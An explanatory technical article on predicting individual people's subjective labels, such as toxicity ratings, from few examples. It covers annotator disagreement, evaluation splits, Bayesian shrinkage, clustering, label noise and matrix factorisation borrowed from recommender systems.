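# Predicting one person's subjective labels from few examples: personalised and user-conditioned classifiers

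## The task: predicting a particular person's label

A personalised classifier predicts how one particular person would label something, while an ordinary classifier gives one answer for everybody. Researchers build personalised classifiers for judgements that vary from person to person, such as whether a comment is toxic or a joke offensive. Dataset builders usually ask several people to label each text and keep only the majority's answer, so the resulting classifier cannot represent the people who disagreed. This problem motivates much of the work on personalised classifiers. The alternative, which keeps every label and treats disagreement as information, is called perspectivism. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) reviews more than 110 papers on learning from disagreement.

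In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), Kumar, Kelley and colleagues asked five American crowdworkers to rate a Twitter comment that called someone "a weirdo making memes online all day like a little lunatic". Two found it very toxic, one moderately toxic, one slightly toxic and one not toxic at all. Kumar and colleagues use "moderately toxic" as the cut-off, so a majority vote labels the comment toxic by three to two and discards two people's opinions. In *Personalization up to a Point* (2025), Moscato, Hu and colleagues count anything above "not at all" as toxic, which leaves one dissenter. Either way, a classifier that gives the comment one label is wrong for at least one rater, however well it handles the text. All five raters chose the same rating for only 15% of the comments, though Kumar and colleagues had deliberately picked many that were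 likely to divide people.

The lost votes can also come repeatedly from the same people. In HS-Brexit, a collection of tweets about Brexit and immigration, six people marked hate speech, of whom three were Muslim immigrants to the UK. *SemEval-2023 Task 11* (Leonardelli, Uma and colleagues, 2023), which used the tweets in a competition, reports that whenever the two groups split completely, the immigrants saw hate and the others did not. The organisers broke these three-to-three ties at random, so chance decided whether the single label agreed with the people most likely to be the targets.

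### Two things to predict

An item is what people judge, such as a comment, a conversation or a pair of chatbot answers. A subjective label is a judgement on which competent people can disagree without any of them being wrong. Whether a label is subjective depends partly on the question. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, asked workers whether a tweet was offensive to them and, separately, whether it could offend anyone. Only the first question is about the worker's own reaction, and pairs of workers gave the same answer to it 74% of the time.

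An annotator is a person whose labels are in a dataset, and a user is the person whose judgement a system must predict. Experiments use annotators in place of users because researchers such as Moscato and colleagues have no access to live user data. However, annotators see comments without their context, and Kumar and colleagues caution that people may react differently to a comment they see in a real conversation, for example if it is aimed at a friend.

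All the labels in a dataset fit into an annotator-item matrix, with one row per annotator and one column per item. Most of its cells are empty. Two different quantities can be estimated from it:

- p(y | x), the probability of label y given item x;
- p(y | x, u), the probability that user u would give label y to item x.

Averaging p(y | x, u) over all users gives p(y | x). For the five ratings of the meme comment, with the cut-off at "moderately toxic", p(toxic | x) is about 0.6. This is a reasonable forecast of how a crowd would divide, but it describes none of the five raters well, because each chose one side. Even p(y | x, u) rarely reaches 0 or 1, since people contradict themselves. Xu and Jurgens cite work by Abercrombie and colleagues in which annotators gave inconsistent answers about a quarter of the time across four language tasks. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) add in *You Are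 What You Annotate* that mistakes are hard to tell from considered opinions. A model that fits a person's labels therefore also fits some of their mistakes.

On MD-Agreement, a set of tweets that crowdworkers labelled for offensiveness, knowing the user u could add at most about 17 percentage points of accuracy over the best classifier that has only the text. Leonardelli and colleagues report that all five annotators agreed on 42% of the tweets, and that the rest divide about evenly between four-to-one and three-to-two splits. A classifier that always guessed the majority label would therefore be wrong on about 17% of the individual labels (0.29 × 0.2 + 0.29 × 0.4), and no classifier that has only the text can do better. Some of that 17% is noise, which information about the user can't predict. Leonardelli and colleagues also selected tweets that were likely to cause disagreement, so the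 possible gain is probably smaller on everyday comments.

Some researchers instead predict the whole distribution of labels, or the typical label of a group. Both are useful, but a system can correctly predict that 40% of people will object to a joke without being able to predict whether a given user will.

### Known users, new users and how to test for each

"Predicting individual labels" covers three problems that differ a good deal in difficulty, and papers do not always make clear which one they address.

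When the user is known but the item is new, the training data includes some of that user's labels. The model can store information about the user and apply it to the new text.

A new user was absent from the training data and provides a few support labels. For example, someone might rate ten comments when setting up a comment filter, and the system has to use those ratings at run time to improve its predictions for that person. In Kumar and colleagues' data, a personal cut-off on a general toxicity score improved the fit for most participants, so very simple adjustments may be enough to help.

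Cold start is the problem of predicting labels for a user who has not labelled anything. The system then has to rely on other information about the user, such as their age or past writing. If it has none, it cannot personalise its prediction, and p(y | x, u) reduces to p(y | x).

The split between training and test data determines which of these an experiment tests. *Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) uses both standard splits. Its instance split tests prediction for known users on new items, since the test texts are new but their annotators may have labelled other texts in the training data. Its annotator split holds out every label from the test annotators, and so tests prediction for new users with no labels. The same text may occur on both sides of the annotator split, so neither split measures the harder task of a deployed filter, which has to predict labels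 for new people on new texts.

Neither split alone tests the case of a new user who supplies support labels. To test it, the experimenter has to split the data by annotator, then divide each test user's labels, giving some to the model as support and scoring it on the rest. This leaves few labels for scoring when people have labelled little. For example, if someone has 31 labels and ten are used as support, 21 remain.

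The choice of split can change a study's conclusion. Orlikowski and colleagues trained a language model, Llama 3 8B, on five labelling tasks, with and without a number in the input that identified the annotator. The number improved predictions substantially on the instance split. It made almost no difference on the annotator split, as expected, because the model had not seen those annotators' numbers in training. A reader who saw only the first result might wrongly conclude that the method would work for new customers.

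Several well-known set-ups test only on annotators who also appear in the training data. Deng and colleagues keep the same annotators in training and test. Ignatev, Paperno and Poesio (2025), in *Hypernetworks for Perspectivist Adaptation*, move a test label into the training data if its annotator would otherwise be missing from it. Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, make sure that every annotator and every text has at least one label in training. Their task should be easier still, because the models can also use other people's labels for the same text. These experiments don't test how well a model predicts the labels of someone who is absent from the training data.

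### How empty the matrix is

In Kumar and colleagues' data, 17,280 annotators labelled 107,620 comments, with five labels for each comment. In a matrix with a row for each annotator and a column for each comment, 538,100 of about 1.86 billion cells would be filled, or 0.03%. Other datasets have very different shapes. *Capturing Perspectives of Crowdsourced Annotators in Subjective Learning Tasks* (Mokhberian, Marmarelis and colleagues, 2023) gives the sizes of three, including the corpus from Sap and colleagues' study of racial bias. In the table, the share of filled cells is the average number of labels per annotator divided by the number of items.

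| Dataset | Annotators | Items | Labels per item | Labels per annotator (average) | Cells filled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues' toxicity data | 17,280 | 107,620 | 5 | 31 | 0.03% |
| MD-Agreement (offensiveness) | 819 | 9,814 | 5 | 60 | 0.6% |
| Racial-bias corpus (offensiveness) | 334 | 1,309 | about 9 | 35 | 2.7% |
| English irony corpus | 74 | 2,884 | 5 | 192 | 6.7% |
| HS-Brexit (hate speech) | 6 | 1,120 | 6 | 1,120 | 100% |

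Ignatev and colleagues list 334 annotators for MD-Agreement and 819 for the racial-bias corpus, with averages of 160 and 14 labels per annotator. The two annotator counts are almost certainly swapped, since Leonardelli and colleagues report more than 800 annotators for MD-Agreement.

A full matrix is not necessarily better than a sparse one. HS-Brexit shows in detail how six people judge, and every pair of them can be compared on all 1,120 tweets, but six people are far too few to reveal how a seventh might differ. Kumar and colleagues' data cover thousands of people, but with only about 31 judgements from each. Kumar and colleagues handed out comments in blocks of twenty, and the same five people rated every comment in a block, so two participants drawn at random will almost never have judged the same comment. This makes it hard to find out directly whether two people have similar taste.

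Averages also hide how unevenly people contribute. In *iLab at SemEval-2023 Task 11 Le-Wi-Di*, Vitsakis, Parekh and colleagues (2023) counted between 1 and 1,988 labels per person in the slightly larger competition version of MD-Agreement, with a mean of 66 and a standard deviation of 144. In the competition's split, 91% of annotators were missing from at least one of the training, development and test sets. Vitsakis and colleagues concluded that modelling individuals was unfeasible on this dataset. That looks too strong, because Mokhberian and colleagues later predicted individual labels on the same tweets better than a majority-vote classifier did, but it is still a fair warning about the many annotators who gave only a few labels.

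### Training and scoring a model

Most of the models use an encoder, a neural network that turns an item's text into a vector (a list of several hundred numbers) so that texts with similar meanings tend to get similar vectors. BERT and RoBERTa are common choices. A further layer converts the vector into a probability for each possible label.

A user embedding is a vector that the model learns for one user. It typically starts as random numbers, and training adjusts it to improve predictions of that user's labels. If a person has no labels in the training data, training hasn't adjusted their embedding, so it carries no information about them.

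Training reduces a loss, a measure of how bad the predictions are. For classifiers this is usually the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the label the person actually chose. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.11 for a probability of 0.9, 0.69 for 0.5 and 2.30 for 0.1, so confident mistakes produce a large loss. The total includes only the filled cells, so an annotator with 1,988 labels contributes 1,988 terms and an annotator with one label contributes one.

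The usual score is macro F1. For each class, precision (P) is the share of the model's predictions of that class that are right, and recall (R) is the share of true cases that the model finds. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2PR/(P + R), and macro F1 is the average of F1 over the classes. Macro F1 penalises a classifier that always predicts the most common class. For example, the annotators of HS-Brexit also marked aggressiveness, which they found in only 7% of cases. A classifier that always answered "not aggressive" would be right 93% of the time, but its F1 would be 0.96 for one class and 0 for the other, for a macro F1 of 0.48. On rating scales, macro F1 treats small and large errors as equally wrong, so Lowmanstone and colleagues use squared error instead.

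Macro F1 for a group of annotators can be either a single score computed on their pooled test labels or the average of their individual scores. Suppose one annotator has 80 test labels and two others have 10 each, half of each person's labels are "toxic", and each model's errors fall equally on both classes. Macro F1 then equals the share of labels the model gets right.

| | Test labels | Model A: correct | Model B: correct |
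|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy labeller | 80 | 72 | 64 |
| First light labeller | 10 | 6 | 8 |
| Second light labeller | 10 | 6 | 8 |
| Macro F1, pooled over labels | | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Macro F1, averaged over people | | 0.70 | 0.80 |

Model A has the higher pooled score because it is more accurate for the person who did most of the labelling. Model B is equally accurate for all three people and has the higher average over people. The same reversal occurs in practice. Mokhberian and colleagues used MD-Agreement to compare a classifier trained on majority votes with one that has a separate output layer for each annotator. The classifier with separate layers had a higher pooled F1 (74.2 against 72.0) but a lower F1 averaged over annotators (61.9 against 66.8).

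The two scores can also diverge when workloads are equal, if some annotators use a label much more often than others. Suppose two annotators label ten comments each, and one calls nine of them toxic while the other calls only one toxic. A model that always answers "toxic" for the first and "not toxic" for the second gets a pooled macro F1 of 0.90, but its average over the two people is 0.47 because it always misses each person's rarer label. The model has learned how strict each person is, but not which comments they find toxic. This may partly explain the results on the irony corpus, where annotators did similar amounts of work and the model with separate layers still scored 66.8 pooled and 57.3 averaged over people.

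## How much a few labels reveal about a person

Developers of a personalised classifier have to decide how much weight to give a user's own labels relative to everyone else's. Statisticians describe this choice in terms of pooling. With full pooling, one model is trained on everyone's labels and used for every user. With no pooling, each user has a separate model trained only on their own labels. Partial pooling gives each user their own parameters but estimates them from both that user's labels and everyone else's.

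Full pooling, which fits one shared model to everyone, is biased for users who disagree with the majority. If someone flags far more comments than average, the shared model will keep underestimating how much they flag, however many labels other people add. Fitting a separate model to each user, or no pooling, removes that bias but has high variance. A model built on five labels depends heavily on which five comments the user happened to see.

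### A worked example of shrinkage

Suppose that the proportion of comments a person flags as toxic varies from person to person, following a Beta(3, 7) distribution with a mean of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.14. This distribution is the prior, which describes what is known about a user's rate before the user has labelled anything. It has the same effect as ten imaginary labels, three of them flags, so after a user has flagged k of n real comments, the estimated rate is (3 + k)/(10 + n).

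Suppose a new user flags four of five comments, a raw rate of 0.80, and the group average is 0.30. The estimate is a weighted average of these two rates, in which the user's own rate has weight n/(n + 10) after n labels. After five labels the weight is one third, so the estimate is 7/15, or 0.47. If the user's total reaches 40 flags out of 50, the raw rate is still 0.80, but the weight rises to five sixths and the estimate to 43/60, or 0.72. Statisticians call the pull towards the group average shrinkage.

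The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) error in the estimated rate, assuming that the prior is right.

| | Full pooling | No pooling | Partial pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all users, 5 labels | 0.138 | 0.195 | 0.113 |
| Average over all users, 50 labels | 0.138 | 0.062 | 0.056 |
| User with a true rate of 0.80, 5 labels | 0.500 | 0.179 | 0.339 |
| User with a true rate of 0.80, 50 labels | 0.500 | 0.057 | 0.096 |

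With only five labels, answering 0.30 for everyone gives a lower average error than relying on the labels alone. The two approaches have equal average error at ten labels. Partial pooling has a lower average error than either, though by fifty labels its advantage over using the labels alone is small. However, shrinkage makes estimates worse than the raw rate for the most unusual people, such as the user with a true rate of 0.80, even after fifty labels. Under this prior, only about three people in 10,000 flag that much.

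The right amount of shrinkage depends on how much people differ. If their rates varied widely, a Beta(0.3, 0.7) prior, worth one imaginary label, might be suitable, and four flags out of five would give an estimate of 0.72. If people were nearly identical, a Beta(30, 70) prior would give 0.32 for the same labels. A hierarchical model estimates this spread from the annotators' labels, along with each person's rate, so the prior's strength doesn't have to be guessed. *Bayesian modeling of multi-species labeling errors in ecological studies* (2024), which estimates how well annotators identify bird species in recordings, reports that somewhat unreasonable priors harmed the non-hierarchical models even with a moderately large number of annotations. When annotations were scarce, the simpler of two hierarchical models gave the better estimates of people's skill.

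A user's raw flag rate also depends on which comments they saw. Someone who flags four of five may be strict or may have drawn five nasty comments, and in a sparse matrix few other people have labelled the same five. *Who and What?* (2026), an analysis of hatefulness ratings, calls such sparse data "partially cross-classified". Hierarchical models can handle them by giving each comment its own parameter, so that flagging a comment everyone flags is only weak evidence that a user is strict.

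### Shrinking a whole model

To tell one comment from another, a classifier needs more parameters than a flag rate, and the same idea applies to them. Let w_0 be the population's parameter vector, learned from everybody's labels, and let L_u(w) be the total loss on user u's labels when the parameters are w. The user's parameters, w_u, are the values of w that minimise

L_u(w) + λ‖w − w_0‖²

The second term is the squared distance between the user's parameters w_u and the population's parameters w_0, multiplied by a number λ that the designer chooses. If λ is zero, the fit depends only on the user's labels (no pooling). As λ grows, w_u is pulled closer to w_0, and in the limit the two are equal (full pooling).

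The Beta example is the special case with a single parameter, the flag rate, squared error as the loss, w_0 = 0.3 and λ = 10. Setting the derivative to zero gives w_u = (k + λw_0)/(n + λ), which is again 7/15 for four flags out of five. Here λ is the number of imaginary labels, provided that L_u is a sum over the user's labels. Machine-learning software often uses the average instead, and then λ has to fall in proportion to 1/n, or the pull towards w_0 will stay equally strong however many labels the user gives. A sensible way to set λ is to hold out some annotators, treat them as new users with five or ten support labels each, and keep the value that best predicts the rest of their labels.

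Xu and Jurgens classify the methods in their survey by type of pooling (they call full pooling "group pooling") and by what each method predicts, which may be a consensus label, one annotator's labels, a group's labels or a distribution. They find that most methods, including the most successful ones, use partial pooling. However, they define partial pooling very broadly, to include hierarchical priors, user embeddings, and networks with a shared encoder and a separate output layer for each annotator. These networks don't constrain the output layers to be similar, so the layer for someone with six labels is fitted to only those six. That may explain why Mokhberian and colleagues' separate layers got a low average over annotators on MD-Agreement.

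### What 31 labels can support

The average annotator in Kumar and colleagues' data gave 31 labels. The simplest personal model has one parameter, a threshold on a general toxicity score above which the filter hides a comment. A more flexible model is a linear layer on top of an encoder. If the encoder turns each comment into 768 numbers, a layer with one output has 769 parameters (768 weights and a constant), or about 25 for every label.

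A threshold can divide 31 comments with different scores in only 32 ways, because it always flags the highest-scoring ones. A linear layer with 769 parameters can usually reproduce any of the roughly two billion possible patterns of 31 yes-or-no labels, including random ones, so a perfect fit is not evidence that it has learned the user's taste. Shrinkage limits this overfitting by penalising differences between the user's weights, w_u, and the population's, w_0. If the encoder stays fixed, w_u can differ from w_0 only by a weighted sum of the labelled comments' vectors. The 31 labels can therefore move the weights in at most 31 of 769 independent directions, and predictions for comments unlike any of the 31 stay close to the population's.

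The threshold is too inflexible to represent a user who tolerates swearing but objects to insults about religion, if the general score ranks the swearing higher. Matrix factorisation, a method from recommender systems, is a compromise that describes each user with a few numbers.

Kumar and colleagues tested personal thresholds on Perspective, a toxicity classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit that scores comments from 0 to 1. The task was to predict whether a participant personally wanted to see a comment. Average accuracy rose from 0.37 with one threshold for everybody to 0.68 with personal thresholds, a relative gain they report as 86%. Accuracy improved for 71.5% of participants.

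The baseline of 0.37 is very poor. Participants did not want to see 37% of the comments that they rated at least slightly toxic, and presumably a smaller share of the rest. So a filter that hid nothing would have been right at least 63% of the time, not far below the personal thresholds. The shared threshold did much worse because Kumar and colleagues chose it to maximise F1 for the comments that people wanted hidden, and F1 does not count acceptable comments correctly left alone. They chose the personal thresholds in the same way, and for 21.6% of participants the best threshold was zero, which hides everything. Participants who wanted nothing hidden got a threshold of 1.0, which is almost guaranteed to be right for them.

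Kumar and colleagues also don't describe a held-out test, so they seem to have scored each threshold on the same labels they used to choose it. With 20 comments per survey, this can make a threshold look much more accurate than it is. If someone answered by tossing a coin for each comment, the most accurate threshold for those 20 answers would match about 13 of them on average, or 66%, but no threshold could be expected to match more than half of the next 20.

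Tuning thresholds for demographic groups helped much less than tuning them for individuals, with a gain of at most 20.6% (for age groups) and none for political groups. But a threshold fitted to thousands of people can hardly overfit, unlike one fitted to a single person, so the comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of individual tuning. A fairer test would be to choose each person's threshold using some of their labels, score it on the others, and compare it with a shared threshold chosen for accuracy.

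### Stable preference and noise

People don't always give the same text the same label twice, so no model could predict a person perfectly, even with unlimited labels. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) asked American crowdworkers to label 50 texts for each of four tasks, then to label the same texts again two weeks later. Thirty people started and 16 finished both rounds of all four tasks. They gave the same answer 74.2% of the time.

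| Task | Same person, two weeks apart | Two different people |
|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness | 74.4% | 68.3% |
| Sentiment | 69.2% | 63.6% |
| Whether one text follows from another | 72.6% | 58.6% |
| Whether an expression refers to something | 80.5% | 76.2% |

All sixteen people were inconsistent, with individual rates of self-agreement ranging from 67.5% to 81.5%. However, Abercrombie and colleagues chose texts on which earlier annotators had disagreed, so people are probably more consistent on ordinary comments. Sixteen people is a small sample, though an earlier study of hate speech by some of the same researchers found almost the same figure, 74.5%.

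Self-agreement may be lower still over longer intervals or with more categories. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, Shvets (2026) had one expert divide three Sumerian myths into segments and give each segment one of seven functions, then repeat the task weeks or months later. The expert's agreement with their own earlier labels was only 0.17 to 0.29 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. However, a study of one expert labelling myths is weak evidence about people who rate comments.

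A model can predict a person's label more accurately than their own earlier label does, because the earlier label is sometimes not their usual answer. If a person gives their usual answer to a text with probability p, independently each time, they will repeat themselves with probability p² + (1 − p)², and a model that always predicts the usual answer will be right with probability p. If p is the same for every text, self-agreement of 0.744 on offensiveness implies p = (1 + √(2 × 0.744 − 1))/2, or 0.85. At the other extreme, the person is certain about some texts and answers the rest at random, with even odds. The random answers would then cover 51% of the texts, and no model could be right more than 74.4% of the time. Other mixtures fall between these cases, so the best attainable accuracy for these texts is between 74% and 85%.

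The same figures can be used to estimate roughly how much of the disagreement is personal. Two people gave different answers on offensiveness 31.7% of the time, and one person gave a different answer the second time 25.6% of the time. If the answers vary as assumed above, stable differences between people account for the 6.1-point gap, about a fifth of the disagreement. By the same calculation, the best classifier with only the text would reach between 68% and 80% accuracy. Knowing the user would then add roughly five or six points on these texts, as long as the uncertainty has a similar shape with and without that knowledge.

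Nobody has found an easy way to tell which labels are slips. Abercrombie and colleagues had two researchers sort texts as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward, hoping to find that people labelled the subjective texts more consistently than the ambiguous ones. The two researchers agreed poorly, and their categories did not explain how consistent people had been. Some of the changed answers may also have been real changes of mind.

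Noise matters most when there are few support labels. If each label matches the user's usual answer with probability 0.85, all five of a new user's labels will match only 44% of the time. Among 31 labels, four or five will not match, and a linear layer with no penalty will fit all of them, so the penalty λ should be larger when the labels are noisier.

### Pooling among similar people

Clustering is a compromise in which people share a model only with those who label similarly. Each cluster has many more labels than any one member, and its model can still differ from one trained on everyone.

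Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, grouped annotators by agreement. They measured each pair's agreement with Cohen's kappa on the items both had labelled, or with the overlap between their sets of labels where an item could have several. They then used k-means clustering to divide the annotators, usually into three groups, and gave each item the majority label within each group. In a Nigerian Pidgin sentiment dataset with 11 annotators, one person had given 7,982 labels and another only 676. An ensemble with one model per annotator had a macro F1 of 24.0, and an ensemble with one model per group reached 51.4. The group-based ensemble did better on 11 of the 15 datasets where they compared the two.

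This is good evidence that pooling helps when some annotators have labelled little, but weaker evidence about personal prediction. Belay and colleagues combined the models' outputs by majority vote and scored them against majority-vote labels, and did not test whether a cluster's model predicts its own members' labels. An annotator who disagrees with the rest of their cluster can also be outvoted, just as in the full dataset. The method needs pairs of people who have labelled the same items, which rules it out for most pairs in Kumar and colleagues' data.

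In *L2CU*, Pitawela, Carneiro and Chen (2026) assign new users to clusters, which they call profiles. They collect 20 labels per class from each training annotator, cluster the resulting lists and train a model for each profile. A new user labels a small set of items with known answers, and a classifier picks the best-matching profile. The system then combines the user's label for each further item with the profile model's prediction.

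Most of L2CU's experiments use image-recognition tasks with right answers, so it treats a user's departures from the consensus as errors to correct, rather than trying to predict them. With subjective labels, it would be correcting people's opinions. The matching step could still be useful, but it needs a lot of labels. With ten classes, a new user has to label 200 images. At the same rate, even a two-class toxicity task would need 40 comments, more than Kumar and colleagues' average of 31. In the image dataset CIFAR-10N, only 159 of 747 annotators had labelled enough to take part.

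Profiles helped in these experiments. On CIFAR-10N, the combined accuracy was 0.989 with two profiles and 0.918 with a single model for everyone. But the clusters overlapped heavily. The silhouette score, which is near 1 for well-separated clusters and near 0 for overlapping ones, was 0.01 on CIFAR-10N and 0.09 on a dataset of clothing images. It is hard to see why such similar profiles should help so much. Pitawela and colleagues also simulated the test labels from each user's estimated pattern of errors, so the results may not hold for labels from real people.

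K-means puts every annotator in a cluster, and L2CU's classifier chooses among the existing profiles, so someone who fits none of them is still assigned one. L2CU turns users away only when its model is less accurate than they are, not when they match no profile. A poor match can be worse for many people than no personalisation. When Pitawela and colleagues deliberately gave users the wrong profile, accuracy on CIFAR-10N fell to 0.92, about the same as with no profiles, but the system failed to improve 29 of the 80 users, compared with 11 under the single model. On the clothing images it failed to improve 71 users, compared with 14.

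If a system can only choose between clusters, more labels won't correct its estimate for a user who fits none of them. Suppose a lenient cluster flags 10% of comments and a strict one flags 50%. A user who flags 80% is assigned to the strict cluster, and their estimate stays at 0.50 however many labels they give, whereas the shrunk estimate in the Beta example reached 0.72 after fifty. One remedy is to replace w_0 in the penalty with the cluster's parameters, so that the user starts from the cluster and moves away from it as labels accumulate. But a system can't tell early on which users will need to move. A typical member of the strict cluster would flag at least four of five comments 19% of the time, so five labels hardly distinguish this user from an ordinary member. Fifty labels would, because the chance that a typical member would flag at least 40 of 50 is about one in 80,000.

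## Latent factors: what recommender systems do with sparse ratings

Recommender systems had to predict personal judgements from sparse data long before toxicity classifiers did. A film service has each customer's ratings of a few films and must predict their ratings of the rest. Many successful systems give each customer a position on several continuous scales rather than assigning them to a cluster, so they can also represent people who fit no cluster. These scales are called latent factors. Each user and each item has a few unnamed numbers, one per scale, and the products of the user's and item's numbers reproduce the observed ratings.

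*Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems* (Koren, Bell and Volinsky, 2009) gives the standard account. Their team was then leading the Netflix Prize, a public competition that offered $1 million to the first team to reduce the error of Netflix's own recommender by 10%. Netflix had released more than 100 million ratings, from one to five stars, by about 500,000 customers on more than 17,000 films, so only about 1.2% of the cells in the customer-by-film matrix were filled.

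Content filtering relies on descriptions of the films or the customers. Collaborative filtering uses only people's past behaviour, such as their ratings. Matrix factorisation, the method Koren and colleagues describe, is a form of collaborative filtering.

### Building the model

The simplest prediction for an empty cell is the average of all the ratings, μ. In Koren and colleagues' example, a user called Joe has not rated *Titanic*, and μ is 3.7 stars. People rate *Titanic* 0.5 stars above the average film, so its item bias, b_i, is 0.5. Joe rates films 0.3 stars below average, so his user bias, b_u, is −0.3. Adding both biases to μ gives a prediction of 3.7 + 0.5 − 0.3 = 3.9 stars.

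So far the model accounts for how strict Joe is, but not for his taste. His bias lowers every prediction equally, so he gets the same ranking of films as everyone else. The bias has the same effect as a personal threshold on a toxicity score.

To represent taste, the model gives each film a vector of factors, q_i, and each user a vector of the same length, p_u. It multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the products, which gives their dot product, q_iᵀp_u. Suppose that there are two factors, which happen to correspond to romance and spectacle, that *Titanic* has the vector (1.0, 0.5) and that Joe has (−0.5, 0.4). The dot product is −0.5 + 0.2 = −0.3, which lowers his prediction to 3.6 stars. The full model is

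r̂_ui = μ + b_i + b_u + q_iᵀp_u

Training sets the factors to whatever numbers best reproduce the ratings, and people can try to interpret them afterwards. In the Netflix data, the first factor had lowbrow comedies and horror films at one end and serious films with strong female leads at the other. The second ran from quirky independent films to mainstream ones. It took a third factor to separate *Annie Hall* from *Citizen Kane*.

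The model learns by minimising the squared error plus a penalty on large parameters, summed over the filled cells:

Σ [(r_ui − μ − b_i − b_u − q_iᵀp_u)² + λ(‖q_i‖² + ‖p_u‖² + b_i² + b_u²)]

Some earlier systems filled the empty cells with guesses before factorising the matrix, which took a lot of computation and could distort the data. The penalty is the shrinkage penalty from the previous section with w_0 set to zero. Zero is a natural choice because, in a model with biases, a user whose factors are all zero has average taste.

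Koren and colleagues describe two ways to minimise this loss. Stochastic gradient descent goes through the ratings one at a time, computes the prediction error e, and changes the user's vector by γ(e·q_i − λp_u), where γ is a small step size. It changes the film's vector in the same way, with p and q exchanged. If Joe liked a film more than predicted, the two vectors move towards each other. Alternating least squares holds the film vectors fixed and solves for the best user vectors, then holds the user vectors fixed and solves for the film vectors, and repeats. Each step has an exact solution because one set of vectors is fixed.

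This form of gradient descent applies the penalty at every rating, so the pull towards zero does not weaken as ratings accumulate unless the designer counts the penalty only once per user. The same was true of the averaged loss in the previous section.

By 2008 the team had combined its entry with another team's, and their blend of more than 100 sets of predictions had an error 9.46% lower than that of Netflix's own recommender. Netflix's root-mean-square error was 0.9514 stars, so the improvement was about 0.09 stars, a small gain for so much effort given that the average customer had supplied about 200 ratings.

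### Why the empty cells can be filled

Matrix factorisation works only if the complete matrix has low rank, at least approximately, meaning that a few factors can reproduce it. Suppose one factor is enough, and Ann rates comment A one point above her baseline (the prediction from the average and the biases) and comment B two points below it. Everyone else's row of differences from the baseline must then be a multiple of Ann's. If Ben rates comment A half a point above his baseline, his missing rating for comment B must be one point below it.

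With k factors, k ratings are enough to determine a new user's whole row if the ratings contain no noise and the items differ enough in their factors. In the one-factor case, Ben's rating of comment A would be useless if A had a factor of zero, because every user would then rate A at their own baseline.

The assumption fails when people's reactions have little in common. If someone objects to jokes about nurses because their mother was a nurse, the model probably can't learn a factor for that from other people's labels. It treats such reactions as noise. In the extreme case, where each user dislikes one item that nobody else minds, the matrix has about as many factors as users, and the filled cells can't be used to predict the empty ones.

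Too few factors can also misrepresent how similar people are to each other. *Neural Collaborative Filtering* (He, Nie and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with four users, whose similarity is measured by how much their sets of chosen items overlap. Among the first three, users 2 and 3 are the most alike, followed by 1 and 2, then 1 and 3. A model with two factors therefore places user 2 between users 1 and 3. User 4 is most like user 1, then user 3, and least like user 2. But any position close to user 1 is nearer to user 2 than to user 3, so two factors can't get the order right. More factors would solve this, but they make it easier to overfit a sparse matrix.

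### Fitting a new user

When a new user arrives, there is no need to retrain the whole model. The system can keep the item factors fixed and estimate only the user's vector, which is the user half of alternating least squares. Let Q be a matrix with one row of factors for each item that the user has rated, and let r be the list of residual ratings, meaning the ratings minus the baseline. The vector that minimises the squared error plus λ‖p‖² is

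p = (QᵀQ + λI)⁻¹Qᵀr

where I is the identity matrix.

Suppose that the first factor measures swearing and the second insults about religion. A new user rates three comments, one with swearing (1, 0), one with a religious insult (0, 1) and one with both (1, 1). The ratings are for toxicity, and the residuals are 1, −1 and 0. This user minds swearing more than most people do and religious insults less. The calculation is:

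- QᵀQ has rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), and Qᵀr is (1, −1).
- With λ = 1, p = (0.5, −0.5).
- With λ = 0, p = (1, −1).

Without the penalty, the model reproduces all three ratings exactly. With it, the predicted residuals are 0.5, −0.5 and 0. A fourth comment with factors (1, −1) has the swearing and less religious insult than the average comment. Its predicted residual is 1 with the penalty and 2 without it. On a scale from 0 to 4 with a baseline of 2.5, this gives ratings of 3.5 and an impossible 4.5. The unpenalised model extrapolates too far because the fourth comment is more extreme in this direction than anything the user rated. If the ratings contain random errors, those errors also affect this prediction twice as much as they do in the penalised model.

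The penalty shrinks some preferences more than others. A user who minded both kinds of comment equally, with a true vector of (1, 1), would get an estimate of (0.75, 0.75) from the same three comments. The estimate keeps three quarters of this preference but only half of any difference between the user's reactions to swearing and religion, because the third comment contains both and so gives no information about that difference. How much the system can learn from a user's labels therefore depends on which items they label.

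When a user has given fewer ratings than there are factors, the formula has a unique answer only if λ is positive. A positive λ also keeps the user at the average on whatever the ratings don't cover. With only the first comment rated, p would be (0.5, 0), so the predictions would change for swearing but stay at the baseline for religious insults. With 50 factors, the calculation only requires solving 50 equations, so it is quick enough to repeat after every label.

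### How recommenders handle cold start

The formula shows how to estimate a user's taste from a few ratings, but not how many ratings a useful estimate needs. MovieLens, a film recommendation site, used to require new users to rate 15 films before it gave them personalised recommendations. GroupLens' *Recommending for new users is surprisingly difficult* tests whether fewer would be enough, by giving three algorithms only a few ratings from some users and checking their predictions against those users' other ratings.

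*Evaluating recommender behavior for new users* (2014) found that, on most measures, even the best algorithm needed at least four ratings from a user to do better than a simple baseline. This baseline was a film's average rating adjusted for how generously the user rates, which is essentially μ + b_i + b_u. A method that predicts from the user's ratings of similar films was still worse than the baseline after 19 ratings. Matrix factorisation had the best overall performance once users had given a few ratings, but its recommendations were the least personalised of the three algorithms compared. With only two or three labels from a new user, it may therefore be best to estimate how strict they are and assume their taste is average.

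#### Side information

To handle users with no ratings, Koren and colleagues add side information. Each attribute, such as an age group or a postcode, gets its own factor vector, and the model adds the vectors for a user's attributes to p_u. A user without ratings has a p_u of zero, so their combined vector is the sum of their attribute vectors. As they rate films, p_u moves the combined vector away from that sum. This shrinks each user's vector towards those of people with similar attributes instead of towards the average user's. The films someone has rented or browsed can contribute vectors in the same way, even if they never rated them.

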